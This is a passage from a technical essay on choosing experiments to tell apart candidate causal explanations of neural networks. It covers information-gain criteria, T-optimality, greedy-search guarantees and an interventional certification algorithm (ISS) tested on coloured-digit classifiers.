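Statisticians met the same problem long before anyone wanted to interpret neural networks. A chemist may have several mechanisms that could explain how fast a reaction runs, and has to decide at which temperature and concentration to measure next. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among mechanistic models*, wanted to maximise the expected information gain. It was hard to compute for noisy measurements, so they maximised an upper bound on it instead. When all the models have the same normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and their parameters are known, the bound is proportional to

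$$\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\, \frac{(y_i - y_j)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the measurement that model $i$ predicts. The full version also allows for uncertainty about each model's parameters, which makes its prediction less precise.

The formula gives high scores to experiments on which plausible models make very different predictions. This is sensible when the noise is large compared with the gaps between predictions, but it can mislead when the noise is small. In the adding network, the source (4, 5, 9) scores $11.25/\sigma^2$, while (7, 9, 9) scores $21.2/\sigma^2$ because its predictions (19, 19, 12 and 25) are more spread out. But H1 and H2 both predict 19, so with little noise (7, 9, 9) gives only 1.5 bits, compared with 2 for (4, 5, 9). For networks whose outputs are nearly deterministic, the entropy of the split is easier to compute and more reliable.

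Another difficulty is that scientific models usually have free parameters. A rival may look wrong at its current parameter values and fit perfectly after a small adjustment. Atkinson and Fedorov (1975) dealt with this in *The design of experiments for discriminating between two rival models*. Their criterion, T-optimality, assumes that one model $\eta_1$ is true and looks for the design that the other model $\eta_2$ fits worst, even after adjusting its parameters $\theta$ as well as possible:

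$$\max_{\xi}\; \min_{\theta}\; \sum_k \xi_k \big[\eta_1(x_k) - \eta_2(x_k, \theta)\big]^2$$

Here a design $\xi$ says what share $\xi_k$ of the measurements to take at each setting $x_k$.

Suppose the true curve is $y = x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and the rival is a straight line through the origin, $y = \theta x$. With $\theta = 1$, the gap between the two is largest at $x = 0.5$, where the curve gives 0.25 and the line gives 0.5. An experimenter who takes $\theta$ as fixed would measure there. But a line with $\theta = 0.5$ meets the curve at $x = 0.5$, so after refitting, measurements there provide no evidence against the rival, however many are taken. A T-optimal design puts about 71% of the measurements at $x = 0.41$ and 29% at $x = 1$, because no line through the origin passes near the curve at both points.

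In practice we don't know which model is true, so Atkinson and Fedorov work sequentially. They fit both models to the data so far, take the next measurement where the fitted predictions differ most, and then fit the models again.

### Refitting a rival's alignment

A high-level model has no free parameters of this kind, but a learned alignment does. T-optimality therefore suggests that a pair of inputs should count as separating two models only if the rival still fails after we refit its alignment. This is an inference from the statistical work, not an established result. Khanzadeh and colleagues say only that networks with distributed representations would first need a learned alignment.

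If the site is not fixed in advance, refitting can let two hypotheses both pass a test on which their predictions differ. For example, an adding network might have a layer that keeps $a$, $b$ and $c$ in separate neurons. For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9), H1 predicts 12 and H3 predicts 9, so the prediction table marks the pair as separating. But if H1's variable is aligned with the neurons for $a$ and $b$ together, and H3's with the neuron for $a$ alone, overwriting the first set gives 12 and overwriting the second gives 9. Both candidates pass on every pair of inputs because they describe different parts of the same layer.

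We can write the requirement in the same form as T-optimality. For a rival $B$, a class of permitted alignments $\Pi$ and a set $D$ of input pairs, the gap that counts is

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \big(\text{share of pairs in } D \text{ on which } B \text{ fails with alignment } \pi\big)$$

The best $D$ makes this minimum as large as possible. If $\Pi$ contains every invertible function, then under the assumptions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem the gap is zero for every $D$, and no experiment can refute $B$. The experimenter therefore also has to limit which alignments $\Pi$ contains.

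Computing the gap requires running the network, so the prediction table can only supply a shortlist of pairs. After picking pairs from it, the experimenter should refit the rival's alignment on pairs of the same kind and test it on fresh ones. If the rival then passes, those pairs didn't separate the models, however different the predictions looked.

### When looking one step ahead is enough

Choosing the most informative next experiment is a greedy method, since it ignores what will be possible afterwards. The alternative is to compare whole plans, which specify what to do after every possible series of results, but the number of plans grows so fast that this is rarely feasible.

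Greedy choice is optimal when there is always a yes/no experiment that splits the remaining equally likely candidates in half. Four candidates then take two experiments, and 64 take six. No method that uses yes/no experiments can do better on average, because each answer gives at most 1 bit of information. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for certification. If the allowed interventions can distinguish $C$ groups of candidates, any method that uses yes/no answers needs at least $\lceil \log_2 C \rceil$ answers in the worst case.

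Usually no experiment gives an exact half. Choosing the most even split available is called generalised binary search, and Dasgupta (2004), in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, proved that it needs on average at most

$$4 \ln \frac{1}{w_{\min}}$$

times as many experiments as the best possible plan, where $w_{\min}$ is the smallest prior weight. With 64 equally likely candidates, the factor is about 17. This rules out a disaster, but it hardly promises a short search. In practice greedy search tends to do far better than such bounds, as it did on the causal graphs of Ghassami and colleagues.

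A stronger guarantee applies when the number of experiments is fixed. It relies on adaptive submodularity, which Golovin and Krause introduced in a 2011 paper of that name. A measure of progress is adaptively submodular if the expected benefit of an experiment never grows as results come in. Choosing experiments greedily then achieves, on average, at least 63% of what the best adaptive plan could achieve with the same number of experiments. The guarantee that Sharifian and colleagues gave for graphs with loops relies on this property.

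The total prior weight of the candidates ruled out has this property when answers are noise-free, but information gain doesn't. In the yes/no version, for example, only H4 predicts "yes" for the source (4, 5, 6). At the start, this source rules out 0.375 of the weight on average and gives 0.81 bits. If another experiment has already ruled out H2 and H3, the same source rules out only 0.25 of the original weight but gives a full bit, because it splits the two remaining candidates evenly. An experimenter who maximises information gain therefore can't rely on Golovin and Krause's theorem, even though the two measures often pick the same experiment.

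Choosing the experiment with the most expected information at each step can miss a budget that planning ahead would meet. Suppose eight equally likely candidate models remain. One experiment has three possible outcomes and splits them into groups of six, one and one, which gives 1.06 bits of expected information. All the other experiments have two possible outcomes and can split any group as evenly as its size allows. Halving the eight gives 1 bit, so this rule picks the three-outcome experiment. Three times in four, that leaves six candidates, which can take three more experiments to tell apart, for a total of four. Repeated halving always takes exactly three, so it guarantees an answer within a budget of three experiments.

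An experimenter who has to fix all the interventions in advance can also choose them greedily, adding at each step the one that separates the most new pairs of candidates per unit of cost. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that this keeps the total cost to at most $(1 + \ln P)$ times the lowest possible, where $P$ is the number of pairs of candidates. This factor is 2.8 for the four candidates of the adding network and 8.6 for 64 candidates. The bound covers only plans fixed in advance, and an adaptive experimenter may achieve a lower total cost.

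### Policies trained in simulation

Planning ahead takes a lot of computation if it has to be redone for every system. Several research groups have instead trained a neural network to choose experiments, using many simulated systems whose true structure is known. The trained network, called a policy, takes the data collected so far and returns the next intervention. The three policies below choose interventions on causal graphs like those in genetics, and none was tested on rival high-level models of a neural network.

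In *Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Annadani, Tigas and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to choose interventions on simulated linear systems with 10 variables. The transformer starts with 50 observations and may then request 10 interventional samples, choosing which variables to set and to what values. After each sample, a separate, pretrained network predicts the causal graph from the data. The graph is a 10 × 10 table whose entries show whether one variable directly causes another, and the reward for an intervention is the increase in the expected number of correct entries. These rewards add up to the total improvement over the prediction made from the initial observations, so the transformer can learn to choose an intervention with a low immediate reward if it leads to a more accurate final graph.

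On 100 new systems, the trained policy ended with close to 76 correct entries, and random interventions with close to 72. The difference was statistically clear, though it might seem too small to be worth the effort. The simulated graphs had about three arrows per variable, or 30 in total, so a guess of "no arrows" would already get about 70 entries right. Both scores are modest compared with that guess, but the policy improved on it by roughly three times as much as random interventions did.

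Two existing methods that re-estimate the graph before choosing each intervention scored lower than the trained policy. They also needed 1,000 such estimates for the 100 systems, whereas the policy ran its network only once per intervention. The policy still beat random choice when the test systems had different kinds of graphs, mechanisms or noise from those in training. Its advantage was smaller on systems with up to 30 variables, and random choice was almost as good when the amount of noise varied within a system.

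The policy had more difficulty with a simulator of gene activity in single cells, because about 74% of the measurements were missing. It outperformed random choice only after five interventions, and on larger gene networks it only matched random choice.

Annadani and colleagues use the count of correct entries as the reward, which is related to expected information gain but not the same. If $q(G \mid \text{data})$ is the guessing network's probability for the true graph $G$, then averaging $\log q$ gives a lower bound on the information gain, up to a constant, but the count worked better in practice. Their guessing network also treats every arrow as independent of the others. In the earlier example of three genes X–Y–Z, with three equally likely graphs, independent arrows would put a probability of 1/9 on X→Y←Z, which the data had already excluded.

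### Designing for one question

Often an experimenter doesn't need to know which candidate is true, only something on which the candidates differ. Suppose the question about the yes/no adding network is whether the site carries the third digit, $c$. H2 and H4 say that it does, and H1 and H3 say that it doesn't. Two sources are each worth 1 bit about the candidates:

| Source | Predict "yes" | Predict "no" | Bits about the candidates | Bits about $c$ |
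|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 9) | H2 and H4 | H1 and H3 | 1 | 1 |
| (8, 7, 1) | H1 and H4 | H2 and H3 | 1 | 0 |

The first source answers the question at once. The second is no help by itself, since either answer leaves one candidate on each side.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning*, build this idea into a trained policy. The experimenter specifies a quantity $z$ that depends on the causal model, such as the effect of one variable on another. The policy $\pi$ then maximises the information about $z$ from the whole series of $T$ experiments:

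$$\mathcal{I}_T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(z \mid h_T)}{p(z)}\right]$$

where $h_T$ is the record of all the interventions and their outcomes. In one of their examples with six variables, the question is what setting $X_3$ to 10 does to $X_5$ and $X_6$. A design that tries to learn all the parameters of the system intervenes on $X_1$ and $X_2$, while one aimed at the question prefers $X_3$ and $X_2$. The policy trained to learn the parameters did learn more about them, but its answer to the actual question was substantially worse.

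The same happened on simulated systems with 10 variables and complicated mechanisms, where a policy trained for the question beat one trained to find the graph. But the advantage depends on the question. In one gene network, the variable of interest was also very informative about the whole graph, and the gap between the policies narrowed. Random interventions also did well in that network.

Zhang and colleagues' method can also be used to learn the whole graph, so they compared it with Annadani and colleagues' policy on graphs of 50 variables with 20 rounds of intervention. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

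| Policy | Sparse graphs with a few hubs | Denser random graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.706 | 0.247 |
| Random interventions | 0.668 | 0.240 |
| Annadani and colleagues | 0.291 | 0.130 |

Choosing interventions made little difference on the denser graphs, where no policy recovered much of the structure. On another measure, how well each policy ranked true arrows above false ones, Annadani and colleagues' policy was the best of the three on both kinds of graph. These mixed results make it hard to say how much a trained policy would help on a large system.

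### Learning from comparisons between experiments

Early experiments yield much more information than late ones, so it is hard to train a policy for choosing experiments on the amount learned. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, report that the benefit of an intervention fell about 500-fold during training. The ranking of the candidate interventions was much more stable, so they train the policy on rankings instead.

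ACE is given the causal graph and has to learn each variable's mechanism, the function that computes it from its causes. At each step, a small language model receives a text description of the graph, the current error for each variable and the latest interventions, and proposes four interventions. ACE tries each one on a copy of the model it is learning and scores it mainly by how much the error falls, with small bonuses for variety and for variables whose mechanisms are still poorly learned. It then carries out the highest-scoring intervention and uses the best and worst proposals to train the language model to prefer proposals like the best one.

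On a system of five variables, ACE reached a median error of 0.61 over five runs, compared with 1.99 over three runs for a Bayesian method that maximises expected information gain and 2.21 for random interventions. One variable had two causes, and its mechanism was the hardest to learn. ACE put 99.8% of its interventions on those two causes. On 30 variables, its lowest error during training averaged 1.95 over three runs, compared with 5.80 for random choice. But its training was unstable, and by the end the average error had risen to 4.13, with a very wide spread.

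The comparison with the Bayesian method is less fair than it looks, because ACE generates real data from the system for each of its four proposals but counts only the one it carries out. Cooper and Velasquez reply that the Bayesian method also evaluates many options at each step. However, that method simulates the outcomes from its own estimates, which it bases on only 10 versions of the model. A Bayesian baseline with more resources might have come closer to ACE.

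The extra trials can't be the whole explanation, because a version of ACE that proposed interventions at random and tried them out in the same way scored 2.10, no better than the simple methods. This version lacked both the language model and its training, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

A trained policy would often be unnecessary for comparing high-level models of a neural network. Zhang and colleagues needed about 7 hours on a graphics processor to train a policy for 10 variables and 40 hours for 30, after which each choice took less than a second. With four candidates and a million input pairs, we can compute every pair's exact expected gain from four million evaluations of a tiny model, with no training. A policy is more likely to be worth training when updating the candidates after each result is slow, as it would be if every update meant refitting several alignments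 on a large network.

### Where the calculation misleads

Expected information gain depends on the prior weights, and these may be little more than guesses. In the yes/no adding network with the base (1, 2, 3), only H1 predicts "yes" for the source (5, 6, 0). Compare it with (4, 5, 9), which splits the candidates two and two:

| Source | Equal weights | H1 at 0.7, the others at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
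| (4, 5, 9) | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |
| (5, 6, 0) | 0.81 bits | 0.88 bits |

An experimenter who strongly favours H1 should test it directly. If H2 is true, that test rules out only H1 and leaves three candidates, whereas an even split of the candidates would have left two. When answers are noise-free and the true candidate is on the list, a bad prior wastes experiments but can't rule out the true candidate. When answers are noisy, a bad prior also affects the conclusion, because a candidate with a very low starting weight needs more evidence to overtake the favourite. Repeating the calculation with equal weights is a quick way to check whether the choice of experiment depends on the prior.

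A trained policy has a built-in prior that comes from the systems used in training. Zhang and colleagues tested their policy on graphs with half as many arrows as the prior assumed, and it still outperformed the alternatives. They acknowledge that a large mismatch between the prior and the graphs would be a problem.

The expectation can also be hard to compute. When candidates have continuous parameters and noisy answers, the probability of an answer is an average over all the candidates, and the formula takes the logarithm of that average. Simulation estimates the average from a limited number of samples, and the logarithm of a noisy estimate tends to be too low. Simulating more answers doesn't remove this bias, which Zhang and colleagues found to be large when there were few inner samples. They instead use a lower bound, which can't overstate the information. It could still lead a policy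 to choose data that are easy for its guessing network to interpret instead of data that are informative, and they say they can't entirely exclude this.

The most serious problem arises when there are too many candidates to list and the experimenter works with a sample. If 1,000 candidates remain and the sample contains 50, any particular rival is missing from 95% of such samples. Suppose the sample for the adding network contains H1, H3 and H4 but not H2. The source (4, 5, 6) then looks ideal, because the three predictions (12, 9 and 15) are all different. The network outputs 12, so only H1 survives, and the calculated expected gain of every further experiment is zero. H2 also predicted 12, but the calculation does not include it.

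An estimated gain of zero is therefore a reason to stop only if the calculation covers the full candidate set. Khanzadeh and colleagues make this point about sampled and trained approximations in general. They also note that using a sample to choose an experiment introduces a subtler bias, because the sample over-represents the candidates that made the experiment look informative, and the survivors no longer reflect the full set. They use one sample to choose interventions and draw a fresh one from the remaining candidates whenever they estimate how wrong the survivors might be.

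A fresh sample can still miss a rare rival, so a deliberate search is also useful. One way is to change a single part of the surviving model and check whether the variant would have given all the same answers. If H1 survives, for example, replacing $a + b$ with either $a + c$ or $b + c$ gives a variant that also predicts 12.

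## Eliminating candidates until no affordable intervention separates them

An experimenter who chooses informative experiments still needs to know when to stop and what they can then claim about interventions nobody ran. Khanzadeh and colleagues address both problems with Interventional Separation Selection (ISS), published as a preprint in September 2026. The experimenter keeps running interventions on which the surviving candidates disagree, and stops when none is left within a cost limit. If the true model was among the candidates, every survivor then correctly predicts the network's output on every intervention within the limit, including those nobody has run.

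### The algorithm

An audit with ISS starts from one observed input, such as a single image. As before, the cost of an intervention grows with its departure from that input. In the simplest version, it is the number of variables that the intervention changes. The separation cost of two candidates $A$ and $B$ is the cost of the cheapest intervention on which they predict different outputs:

$$k(A, B) = \min\,\{\,c(q) : A(q) \neq B(q)\,\}$$

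Here $q$ ranges over the intervention family, $c(q)$ is its cost, and $A(q)$ is the output that $A$ predicts. If two candidates agree on every intervention in the family, their separation cost is infinite. The radius $R$ is the highest cost that the experimenter allows for a single intervention. The search goes as follows.

1. Form the candidate set from all the candidates that fit the observations.
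2. Find the cheapest intervention on which at least two survivors predict different outputs. If it costs more than $R$, or there is none, stop.
3. Run it on the network.
4. Remove every candidate that predicted a different output, and return to step 2.

Two candidates that disagree can't both be right, so each round removes at least one and the search always ends. If none survives, none of the original candidates was right.

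Suppose that, in the adding network with the base (1, 2, 3), the cost of an interchange intervention is the number of digits in which the source differs from the base. Changing one digit can separate any two of H1 to H4, so every separation cost is 1. ISS breaks ties by choosing the most even split, so it changes the last digit first, for example with the source (1, 2, 7). H1 and H3 predict 6, while H2 and H4 predict 10. A second single-digit intervention separates the remaining two, for a total cost of 2. The source (4, 5, 9) would have separated all four at once, but at a cost of 3.

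An experimenter who wants to run the network as few times as possible would prefer the single intervention. Ranking interventions by how far they depart from the observed input makes more sense when small changes are more realistic than large ones, or when the aim is a guarantee for everything close to that input.

### Why the stopping rule gives a certificate

Assume that the true model $T$ is in the initial candidate set and that the outcomes are free of noise. The proof of the guarantee is then short:

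- ISS removes only candidates whose prediction differs from the network's output. The prediction of $T$ never does, so $T$ survives.
- When ISS stops, no two survivors disagree on any intervention that costs $R$ or less.
- Since $T$ is one of the survivors, all the others agree with $T$, and therefore with the network, on all of these interventions.

Any rule for choosing interventions gives the same guarantee if it ends by checking that no affordable intervention separates the surviving models. A better rule only reaches that guarantee with fewer resources. The check uses only the survivors' predictions, so the experimenter can run it without knowing which model is true. If the budget runs out early, the survivors still agree with the network on every intervention that takes fewer resources than any that separates two of them.

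No amount of observational data can provide such a certificate on its own. If two candidates fit all the observations but disagree on a share $d$ of the interventions, any model an observer reports differs from at least one of them on a share of at least $d/2$ of the interventions. The observer can't adapt the report to the true candidate, because the data would have looked the same whichever one was true. Choosing the report partly at random doesn't help, because the same bound then holds for the average error.

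This floor exists only because some combinations never occur in the data. With 60,000 images, the image classifiers' disagreement with the shape-based label fell from 26% to 3% of single-digit edits when one training digit in ten had a random colour.

When observations are noisy, a few errors can make the true model fit slightly worse than a rival and exclude it before the first intervention. Khanzadeh and colleagues therefore keep every candidate that fits almost as well as the best one. They calculate the margin so that the true model stays in the set with probability at least $1 - \delta$, and the certificate then holds with at least that probability. A larger candidate set usually takes more interventions to reduce.

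Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a different kind of guarantee for a single circuit. They use neural network verifiers, programs that can prove that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a region. They give the full network and a copy of the circuit the same input, and prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance within that region. This guarantee covers infinitely many inputs and doesn't depend on having the right explanation in a list of candidates. But several circuits could pass the same test, so it can't be used to choose between them.

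### How many interventions a certificate takes

Two candidates are in the same class if they agree on every intervention within the radius. ISS only has to separate candidates in different classes. Separating $C$ classes with yes/no answers takes at least $\lceil \log_2 C \rceil$ interventions in the worst case.

This is because complete runs on models from two different classes must give different strings of answers, and neither string can be the beginning of the other. Otherwise the experimenter would ask the same questions, get the same answers and stop at the same point with the same certificate, which would be false for one of the two models. So $C$ classes need $C$ strings, none of which is the beginning of another. There are at most $2^T$ such strings with no more than $T$ answers each, so $2^T$ must be at least $C$.

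Always running the lowest-cost separating intervention can take far longer than necessary. For $n$ candidates, Khanzadeh and colleagues prove only that the total cost of this rule is at most $(n - 1)R$. For example, there might be 64 candidates and two kinds of yes/no intervention, one that costs 1 and tests whether a particular candidate is right, and another that costs 1.1 and splits the remaining candidates in half. The lowest-cost rule tests candidates one at a time and may cost 63 in total, while halving costs 6.6. A rule that maximises information per unit of cost would start by halving, which initially gives 0.91 bits per unit, compared with 0.12 for testing one candidate.

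Some greedy rules have better guarantees than the cheapest-first rule. *Auditing* (2013), which studies learning when the cost of a question depends on its answer, shows that the worst-case cost of an adaptive greedy rule is at most $\ln(n - 1) + 1$ times the lowest possible, where $n$ is the number of candidates. For 64 candidates this factor is 5.1. The cheapest-first rule has the advantage of settling disagreements close to the observed input first, so the radius it can certify never shrinks during the search.

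Fixing all the interventions in advance turns the problem into set cover. The elements to cover are the pairs of candidates that some intervention within the radius separates, and each intervention covers the pairs it separates. The design must cover every such pair at the lowest total cost. A short proof then gives the earlier bound, that the greedy design costs at most $1 + \ln P$ times the lowest possible cost for $P$ pairs.

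Suppose that $m$ pairs are still uncovered and that the best design costs $\mathrm{OPT}$. That design covers all $m$ of them, so at least one of its interventions covers $m/\mathrm{OPT}$ or more of them per unit of cost. The greedy choice does at least as well, so it pays at most $\mathrm{OPT}/m$ for each new pair. As $m$ falls from $P$ to 1, the total is at most

$$\mathrm{OPT}\left(\frac{1}{P} + \dots + \frac{1}{2} + 1\right) \;\le\; (1 + \ln P)\,\mathrm{OPT}$$

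For $n$ candidates, $\ln P$ is about $2 \ln n$. When all interventions cost the same, a tighter analysis lowers the greedy factor to about $1.14 \ln n$, according to *Improved Approximability Result for Test Set with Small Redundancy* (2007). The paper also cites a proof that no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below $\ln n$ by any fixed percentage, unless a widely held assumption about hard problems is false, so there is little room for a better general method.

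### Three coloured digits

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested ISS on a version of the earlier image task, in which the label is whether the pointer selects a large digit. A small pointer selects the left digit and a large one selects the right. The ink is now pure red or pure green, and in the observed images every large digit is red and every small one is green.

They built each network so that a separate encoder reads each digit and reduces it to one bit. A small network then computes the output from the three bits. What the experimenter has to find out is how each bit depends on the digit's size and colour:

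| The bit depends on | Small, green | Small, red | Large, green | Large, red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The observations fix the outer columns but give no information about small red or large green digits. Each of three digits has four possibilities, so there are 64 candidates. An intervention can recolour a digit or swap it for a digit of the other size in the same colour. Each change counts as 1 towards the radius, so $R = 2$ allows 21 different interventions.

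Consider an image with a large red pointer, a small green left digit and a large red right digit. The pointer selects the right digit, and the output is 1. We can work out by hand what ISS does:

- Recolouring the pointer makes it large and green. If its bit stays at 1, so does the output. If its bit drops to 0, the pointer selects the left digit and the output becomes 0. Swapping the pointer tests its bit for a small red digit in the same way.
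- Recolouring or swapping the right digit shows directly what its bit does.
- Changing only the left digit shows nothing, because the pointer doesn't select it.

Four single changes therefore settle the pointer and the right digit. To test the left digit, the experimenter must change it while also redirecting the pointer. Recolouring redirects the pointer if its bit follows colour, and swapping does if the bit follows shape. The experimenter already knows which applies, so two more interventions with two changes each are enough. The total is six interventions and eight changes.

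If the pointer's bit depends on either shape or colour, redirecting the pointer takes two changes. Testing the left digit takes a third, which exceeds the radius. ISS then stops after four interventions with four candidates left, which differ only in how the network reads the left digit. The certificate is still correct, because all four agree with the network on all 21 interventions.

A fixed design has to cover every way the network might read the pointer. It needs the four single changes, plus both ways of redirecting the pointer for each of the left digit's two unknown values, for a total of 12 changes. If the network reads shape, someone who knows the true model and only has to rule out the others needs only seven changes. Swapping the pointer while recolouring the left digit gives an output of 0 only if the swap redirects the pointer and the left digit still counts as small, so that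 output confirms both facts in one intervention.

### Results with 64 candidates

Khanzadeh and colleagues audited 50 networks, each on 50 observed images. They trained 20 on the task, with colour matching size always, usually or half the time, and another 20 to follow a known row of the table for each digit. None of the 64 candidates fully describes the other ten. For the first 40 networks, with image edits and $R = 2$, the average costs were as follows.

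| Method | Variables changed |
|---|---|
| Learner told the true model | 7.0 |
| ISS, cheapest separating intervention | 8.6 |
| ISS, most information per unit of cost | 8.6 |
| Fixed greedy design | 15.1 |
| Random interventions until the same test says stop | 25.9 |

ISS never needed more than six interventions, which equals $\lceil \log_2 C \rceil$ here, so no method could have guaranteed fewer. Running all 21 interventions would change 36 variables in total, so random interventions did only moderately better than running them all. Across all the radii and intervention families tested, the fixed design changed more variables than ISS in 4,887 of 15,000 cases and fewer in only 15.

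Choosing the intervention that gave the most information per variable changed made almost no difference compared with choosing the one that changed the fewest variables. At radii of 1, 2 and 3, both rules required changing 3.0, 8.6 and 9.4 variables on average. The task probably explains much of this, because each unknown value in the table is a separate yes/no fact, and the smallest intervention that separates the surviving candidates often tests just one of these facts, which splits the candidates evenly. The two rules would behave very differently with candidates like those in the halving example.

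The networks trained only on images where colour matched size scored perfectly on ordinary images, the best result of any group. But they relied on colour, and a model based on shape mispredicted 52% of the interventions on them at $R = 2$. Any model an observer might report would mispredict at least 36% of these interventions, averaged over images, for at least one network that fits the same observations.

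The certificates were correct in all 53,496 runs in which the true model was among the candidates, which Khanzadeh and colleagues checked by running every intervention within the radius. The theorem already guarantees this result, so these runs mainly test the code. That is still useful, since they report using generative AI to write some of the code and help with the proofs. The networks trained to follow known rows are a better test of whether the method describes the network. ISS recovered the intended rows on 98% of images. On the rest, the network hadn't learned the intended row for some handwriting, and the certificate described what the network did instead.

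Khanzadeh and colleagues also ran the audits with interchange interventions that overwrite the digits' bits. The average cost at $R = 2$ was 9.0, slightly higher than with image edits alone, but the certificates covered more. An overwrite can redirect the pointer with one change even if its bit depends on either shape or colour, so the audits can reach the left digit.

### Candidate sets too large to list

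Each unknown yes/no fact doubles the number of candidates, so 40 unknown facts give about a trillion candidates. ISS can handle such sets without listing their members. In the example image, one intervention swaps the pointer and recolours the left digit. Let $p$ and $l$ be the unknown values of the pointer's bit and the left digit's bit when each digit is small and red.

| $p$ | $l$ | Output | Candidates |
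|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

Three cases cover all 64 candidates. If the network outputs 1, the experimenter can record this as the inequality $p + l \ge 1$, where both variables must be 0 or 1. Each later result adds more inequalities, and more complicated cases need some extra variables. A solver for integer programs, which are sets of inequalities with whole-number unknowns, can then check whether another intervention separates any survivors. The intervention separates at least two if the solver finds one solution that leads to an output of 0 and another that leads to 1. If no intervention within the radius separates any survivors, the certificate covers the full set exactly.

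*Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (2025) also avoids listing the candidates. For each possible input, its method estimates how many of the remaining decision trees would answer 0 and how many would answer 1, then picks the input with the most even split. These estimates help in choosing a question but can't prove that no separating question is left, so a certificate would still need an exact check.

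The integer programs can take exponentially long in the worst case, and some difficulty of this kind is unavoidable. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether two candidates have a separating intervention within a given cost. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

The proof starts from an NP-complete problem, finding inputs that make a logical formula true. For any formula that is false when all its inputs are 0, candidate $A$ computes the formula, and candidate $B$ is identical except that it always outputs 0. Both fit an observation in which all the inputs are 0. If the experimenter can set only the inputs, the candidates disagree exactly when the chosen inputs make the formula true, so a fast method for finding separating interventions would also solve the formula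 problem quickly.

It is easier to tell whether two candidates can be separated when the experimenter can set and read every variable and each rule has only a few inputs. The experimenter can look for a rule that differs between the candidates, hold its inputs at values where the two versions disagree, and read the result. Finding the intervention that separates them with the fewest resources is still hard. Limiting how many variables an intervention may change avoids the worst case, because the experimenter can then go through all the interventions in order of the resources they need.

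### Colours on a continuous scale

In the main experiment, a digit's colour can lie anywhere between green (0) and red (1). Each encoder produces a number between −1 and 1 instead of a bit, and the network outputs a probability. Recolouring a digit counts as a distance equal to the change in colour, and swapping the digit counts as a distance of 1, so a radius of 0.5 allows only recolouring.

A candidate now specifies 72 numbers, and the observations leave 69 of them unknown or known only within bounds. There are infinitely many candidates, so ISS counts two as separated only if their predicted probabilities differ by more than 0.05. The certificate guarantees agreement with the network to within the same tolerance. To determine exactly whether a separating intervention remains, ISS solves mixed-integer programs, in which only some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. An average run solved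 223 of these programs in 0.3 seconds on one processor core.

For the 15 networks that the candidates could describe, ISS needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, out of about 212 within the radius. Networks that rely on colour needed 7.6, while those trained with random colours on about half of the digits needed 21.1. The latter rely on shape, and their responses vary with the handwriting, so the observations had narrowed down the candidates less. Doubling the radius to 1 raised the average to 37.6 interventions out of 757 and increased the total cost more than fivefold.

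The true values were within the bounds for 96% of images, and all 1,728 runs on those images gave correct certificates. On the remaining images, the true values were outside the bounds from the start, and 12% of the certificates were wrong.

### Where the savings come from

ISS saves effort by skipping interventions on which all the survivors agree and picking the lowest-cost one from the rest. To measure each effect, Khanzadeh and colleagues compared ISS with two rules that pick at random, one from the separating interventions and the other from all interventions within the radius. All three used the same stopping test. They also tried a larger task with 4,096 candidates and six digits, two of which are pointers that select one of the other four. The table gives the average total cost. Its six-digit rows are for networks trained only on inputs in which colour matched size.

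| Task and interventions | Random | Random separating | Cheapest separating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three digits, edits, $R = 2$ | 25.9 | 11.3 | 8.6 |
| Three digits, edits and overwrites, $R = 2$ | 95.3 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| Six digits, edits, $R = 3$ | 549.5 | 35.5 | 22.1 |
| Six digits, edits and overwrites, $R = 3$ | 2,864.6 | 36.9 | 22.1 |
| Continuous colours, edits, $R = 0.5$ | 33.9 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
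| Continuous colours, edits and overwrites, $R = 1$ | 968.8 | 24.1 | 20.0 |

Most of the saving comes from skipping interventions that can't separate any of the remaining candidates. With continuous colours and $R = 0.5$, this alone reduces the cost from 33.9 to 5.3, and choosing the lowest-cost separating intervention reduces it further to 4.0. Skipping saves more when more interventions are available, since most overwrites in the six-digit task separate no remaining candidates. Across these tasks, choosing the lowest-cost separating intervention saves another 17% to 40%.

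Even that smaller gain may overstate the benefit of choosing interventions carefully in a neural network, where changing two variables usually takes no longer than changing one. At $R = 2$ each intervention makes at most two changes, so the random separating rule's 11.3 changes could have come from as few as 5.7 interventions on average, about the same as the 5.8 interventions the cheapest-first rule used. I would therefore put more effort into building a good prediction table and removing the rows on which all the candidates agree than into deciding which of the remaining rows to run first.

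### How far the results reach

The networks in these experiments are small. Each digit has its own encoder, which ends in a single unit that carries exactly one high-level variable, so nobody had to search for an alignment. In a language model, the experimenter would first have to learn an alignment, and a rival might then pass a separating test after its alignment is refitted. The certificate does not cover alignments outside the candidate set.

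The experimenter also knew which variables each rule depends on, and the observations had already shown how the pointer selects a digit. Only the response to unfamiliar combinations of shape and colour was unknown. Choosing between H1 and H2 in the adding network is a different problem because they differ in which digits the site depends on. ISS can still compare them if someone lists both, but the integer programs described here search only over unknown values within a known structure.

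Exact separation also requires a finite list of interventions. In the continuous experiment the digits could take only eleven colours, so the certificates don't cover the colours in between.

Each certificate applies only to changes to one image. A network may respond differently to another handwritten 7, so each image needs its own audit. At the average rate of the continuous experiment, auditing 1,000 images would take about 13,600 interventions. A claim about images in general would also need a statistical argument, such as the confidence intervals that *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) computes for an explanation's average score.

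## What happens when no candidate is right

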